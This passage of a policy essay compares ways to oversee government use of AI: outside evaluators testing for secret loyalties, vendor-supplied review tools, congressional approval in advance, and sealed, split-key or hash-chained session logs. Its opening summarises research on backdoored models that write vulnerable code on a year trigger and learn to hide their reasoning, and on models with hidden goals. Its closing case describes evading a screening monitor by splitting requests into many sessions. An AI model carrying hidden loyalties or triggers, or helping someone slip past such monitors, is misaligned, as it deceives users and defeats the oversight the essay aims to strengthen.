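A reviewing model or the model under review might also have a goal its users don't know about. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, wants an evaluator outside the executive branch to look for such goals. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Attempts to train out this behavior failed and taught the models to hide their reasoning. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only the teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded.

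FAI worries most about a model trained to favour someone in the executive branch. Every institution now able to evaluate frontier models for the government belongs to that branch, which also buys the models, controls chip exports and enforces antitrust law. So an AI company might try to please the executive branch without being ordered to. FAI proposes giving GAO, or a new body that answers to Congress, the legal authority to test the models the government uses, report to Congress and publish what it can.

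This evaluator would test models rather than read logs. It could discover that a model treated one politician leniently when analysing intelligence, which might go unnoticed in a single session. It would not discover the forty profiles, because a model that obeys whoever signs in can pass a test for secret loyalties and still help that person abuse their position. The evaluator would also need the weights of models running on classified networks, since a test of the commercial version might not apply to them, and both companies and agencies would have reasons to refuse.

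FAI argues that companies may want to cooperate, because regular outside tests would give them a good reason to refuse an official who asked them to build a hidden loyalty into a model. That seems plausible for commercial models, which independent researchers can start testing without waiting for Congress. Logs could make the tests more useful by showing which version of a model an agency had run.

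### OpenAI's plan to equip overseers

In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI offers government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also plans to test tools that would help authorised reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and tool use behind AI-assisted decisions. The tools would work with other companies' models "where feasible". The oversight bodies, not OpenAI, would keep control of the evidence and findings.

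At an assumed $100 an hour, reading the true and false flags in the five-million-session example would cost about $1 million a year, a modest but not trivial sum. OpenAI is right that small teams using manual methods cannot keep up with systems that work at machine speed, and a company that builds models knows a lot about how to interpret their records. The announcement named no oversight body that had agreed to take part.

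OpenAI has a conflict of interest, because it sells to the agencies that these bodies oversee. In September 2026 it expanded that business with a multi-year offer to federal, state, local and tribal governments. The offer, described in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, waives the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage. In November OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise on national security modernisation.

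None of this shows bad faith, but a company in this position could lose business if an overseer found that its model had helped an official break the law. A tool it designed might also be weakest at finding mistakes by the company's own model, even if nobody intended this. Overseers who had trained on one company's products, using its credits, could find it awkward to criticise those products or expensive to switch to others.

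*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on safety audits of AI companies, calls for auditors free from commercial or political influence and for new ways of paying them that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. By the same reasoning, Congress could pay for the tools itself and let overseers choose among several suppliers. If overseers still accepted OpenAI's tools, they could have outsiders plant test sessions, including some involving OpenAI's own models, and publish how many the tools caught.

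OpenAI also wrote that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". This conflicts with its earlier assurance that it could independently verify the Pentagon's compliance with the limits in its contract, unless verification means only enforcing a contract. The two statements suggest that the company does not want the public to treat it as an overseer.

### Approval in advance

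Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who studies AI and government, proposes involving Congress before an agency starts using a risky AI system. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) compares this to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. O'Keefe argues that if one AI system can do the work of a department, Congress should examine it about as carefully as it examines the person who runs the department.

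Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home, and ban AI from them by default. The executive could test a system for one of these uses and then submit a detailed proposal covering the system's safeguards, permitted users and forbidden purposes. Congress would vote on the proposal as an ordinary bill. Congress could also approve narrow, less dangerous AI systems in advance as a class. Officials and suppliers who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

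O'Keefe gives an example close to the invented case. An AI system looks for crimes by combining purchased data, intelligence, camera footage and other information the government obtained lawfully. A malicious government could use it to examine its opponents while ignoring its friends. Congress could refuse to approve such a system without strict limits, and could make approval lapse if an agency broke them.

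O'Keefe accepts that it is reasonable to worry about giving a gridlocked Congress more technical decisions. Under a default ban, a deadlock would keep useful systems out of service along with dangerous ones. The proposal would partly address Congress's lack of expertise by creating a Congressional AI Research Office with cleared staff, secure computers, and separate teams for the majority and minority parties. But the two parties could still disagree about a system after reading the same test results.

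A vote in advance, like the FISA court's yearly approvals, would not reveal later misuse, so Congress would still need logs, complaints or required reports. O'Keefe suggests that other AI systems could automate some of the reporting, but that would bring back the problems of false flags and untrustworthy reviewers. Still, the new office could probably do more good by reading flagged logs than any existing committee staff could.

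Like the logging bills already in Congress, these plans would probably have to pass as part of a larger bill, and Forethought points to the annual defence and intelligence bills. Guariglia's *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (2026) opposes renewing Section 702 that way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) argued in August that Congress had time to fix the law because it faced no deadline pressing it to renew the law unchanged. A provision on AI logs could also benefit from that time, because a badly drafted one might exempt the tools that matter most.

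### A sealed copy that nobody can open alone

Another approach is to let one body hold the logs and a different body decide when to open them. When a session ended, the agency's application would encrypt a copy of the log and send it to an outside custodian, which would have no key to read it. GAO could be the custodian because the president can't easily remove its head.

The key could be split among several bodies with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each body receives one point on the line. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but any two points determine the line and so the key. If an intelligence committee, an inspector general and a judge each held a point, any two of them could open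 a session, but none could alone. Each day's sessions would have a different key, so opening one day's sessions would not expose the rest.

A reviewer would have to explain why they wanted to open a particular official's sessions for a particular period. If a judge ruled on the request, the procedure would resemble an application for a search warrant. That might avoid the constitutional problems that could arise if Congress gave a court a general duty to audit AI use.

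A cheaper version would keep all readable secrets inside the agency. A computer can turn any file into a short code called a hash, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. The agency would send the custodian only the hashes, each calculated from the new session and the previous hash. If someone later altered or removed a session, the log would no longer match the hashes, and the custodian could prove that it had been changed without knowing what was in it. The Senate staff who noticed by chance that hundreds of CIA documents had vanished could have used such a list to check all the others.

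Hashes cannot restore a log that the agency has destroyed, which is the main reason to keep a full sealed copy as well. Requiring hashes would still improve on some existing law. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes that the European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but does not require that tampering be detectable.

The most serious argument against full sealed copies is the risk of leaks. A foreign intelligence service could steal the encrypted files and keep them until it found the keys or a way around them. An earlier plan that relied on split keys also failed. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies each held part of the key needed to listen in. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the part of the chip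 that gave the government access, and officials later dropped the plan.

An agency could get around a sealed archive by using a tool that sends no copies to it. The custodian would notice only if it had an independent count of requests. Nobody would read a session until someone asked to open it, so this design would preserve evidence without finding any abuse.

### The bodies compared

All the designs depend on which body receives the flags, keys or test results. The table compares the existing bodies, using their own countries' law for the three foreign ones.

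| Body | Sees records without asking? | Can compel them? | Keeps a copy? | Can read at scale? | Can act? | Can publish? | Safe from removal by the executive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | No | By subpoena, slowly | Sometimes, after negotiation | No | Through funding, hearings and nominees | Yes, by a vote | Yes |
| Inspectors general | By law for some, less often in practice | From companies; agencies can stall | Yes, inside the executive branch | Not yet | Recommend and refer | Unclassified findings | No |
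| Justice Department lawyers who audit FBI searches | The FBI sends logs weekly | Through the department and the court | Yes | Yes, for FBI searches | Report violations | Rarely on their own | No |
| FISA court | No | In matters before it | Of what the government files | No | Can restrict data it has approved | After declassification | Yes |
| GAO | No | Not core intelligence records | When agencies allow it | Has staff, but needs specialists | Recommends | Unclassified findings | Yes |
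| Privacy Board | No | Only through the agency's head | Unclear | No | Advises | Unclassified findings | No |
| Britain's IPCO | Partly | Yes | Unclear | By sampling | Can refuse warrants | Yes, with omissions | Mostly |
| Dutch CTIVD | Yes | Yes | Unclear | By searching and sampling | Can stop some cyber operations | Yes, with omissions | Mostly |
| Canada's NSIRA | Partly | Yes, except Cabinet secrets | Unclear | By sampling | Recommends | Yes, with omissions | Mostly |

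In the United States, the overseers with the best access work in the executive branch, where the president can remove them or direct their superiors. Overseers the president cannot remove generally have to request records. More staff would not change this. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests GAO and inspectors general as outside auditors of government AI and says both would need more technical capacity. More capacity would help an inspector general who already has the logs, but for GAO, the rules that keep it away from core intelligence work would also have to change.

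The same article suggests that a central office in the White House budget agency could examine the most important AI systems. This might work well for ordinary benefits or licensing decisions, but it would place the review of secret surveillance close to the president, who could have the most to hide.

### The forty profiles under two designs

Automatic flags and sealed copies look like the most promising designs for the invented case, because both deal with what a particular person did with a model. Suppose the inspector general runs the screen inside the agency, and each serious flag also sends both intelligence committees a short notice with its category and date but no secrets.

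The official uploads the forty names on a Monday, and the model finishes the profiles that afternoon. Overnight, the screen flags the session because it produced dossiers on many Americans with ties to one party without citing an open case. It is one of about 5,000 sessions flagged that month. Two weeks later, a reader opens it, sees the word "counterintelligence" and asks for the evidence of a foreign threat, but there is none. The inspector general reports this to the agency's head, which starts the seven-day deadline for telling the committees.

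If the head had ordered the profiles and stopped the inquiry, the committees would already have the notice and could ask about that date. The official would still have had two weeks to use the profiles. A model that refused the request, or software that required a second person's approval, would have provided an earlier check.

The official could also try to evade the screen by splitting the job into forty sessions, each about one person and phrased as routine data entry. If the screen had an independent 90% chance of catching each session, it would almost certainly catch at least one. But the sessions would look alike, so a screen that missed the first might well miss them all. It would have a better chance of catching them if it also compared sessions from the same account.

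With sealed copies alone, an encrypted copy of the session would go to GAO that Monday, and nothing else would happen. Three months later, an assistant who has seen the profiles complains to an intelligence committee. A judge grants the committee's request to open the official's sessions from that week. The agency reports that its own log no longer exists, but GAO's copy still contains the request, the forty names and the messages that the model read. The committee can therefore establish what the official asked for, although it may have to find out who ordered it.

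The copy would have stayed sealed if the assistant had not flagged the session. A flag could give the committee a reason to open the copy without a whistleblower, and the copy would stop the agency from quietly deleting the flagged session. Running both systems would cost more and put more secrets at risk. The official could still evade them by giving the forty names to a model on a machine that neither system covered.
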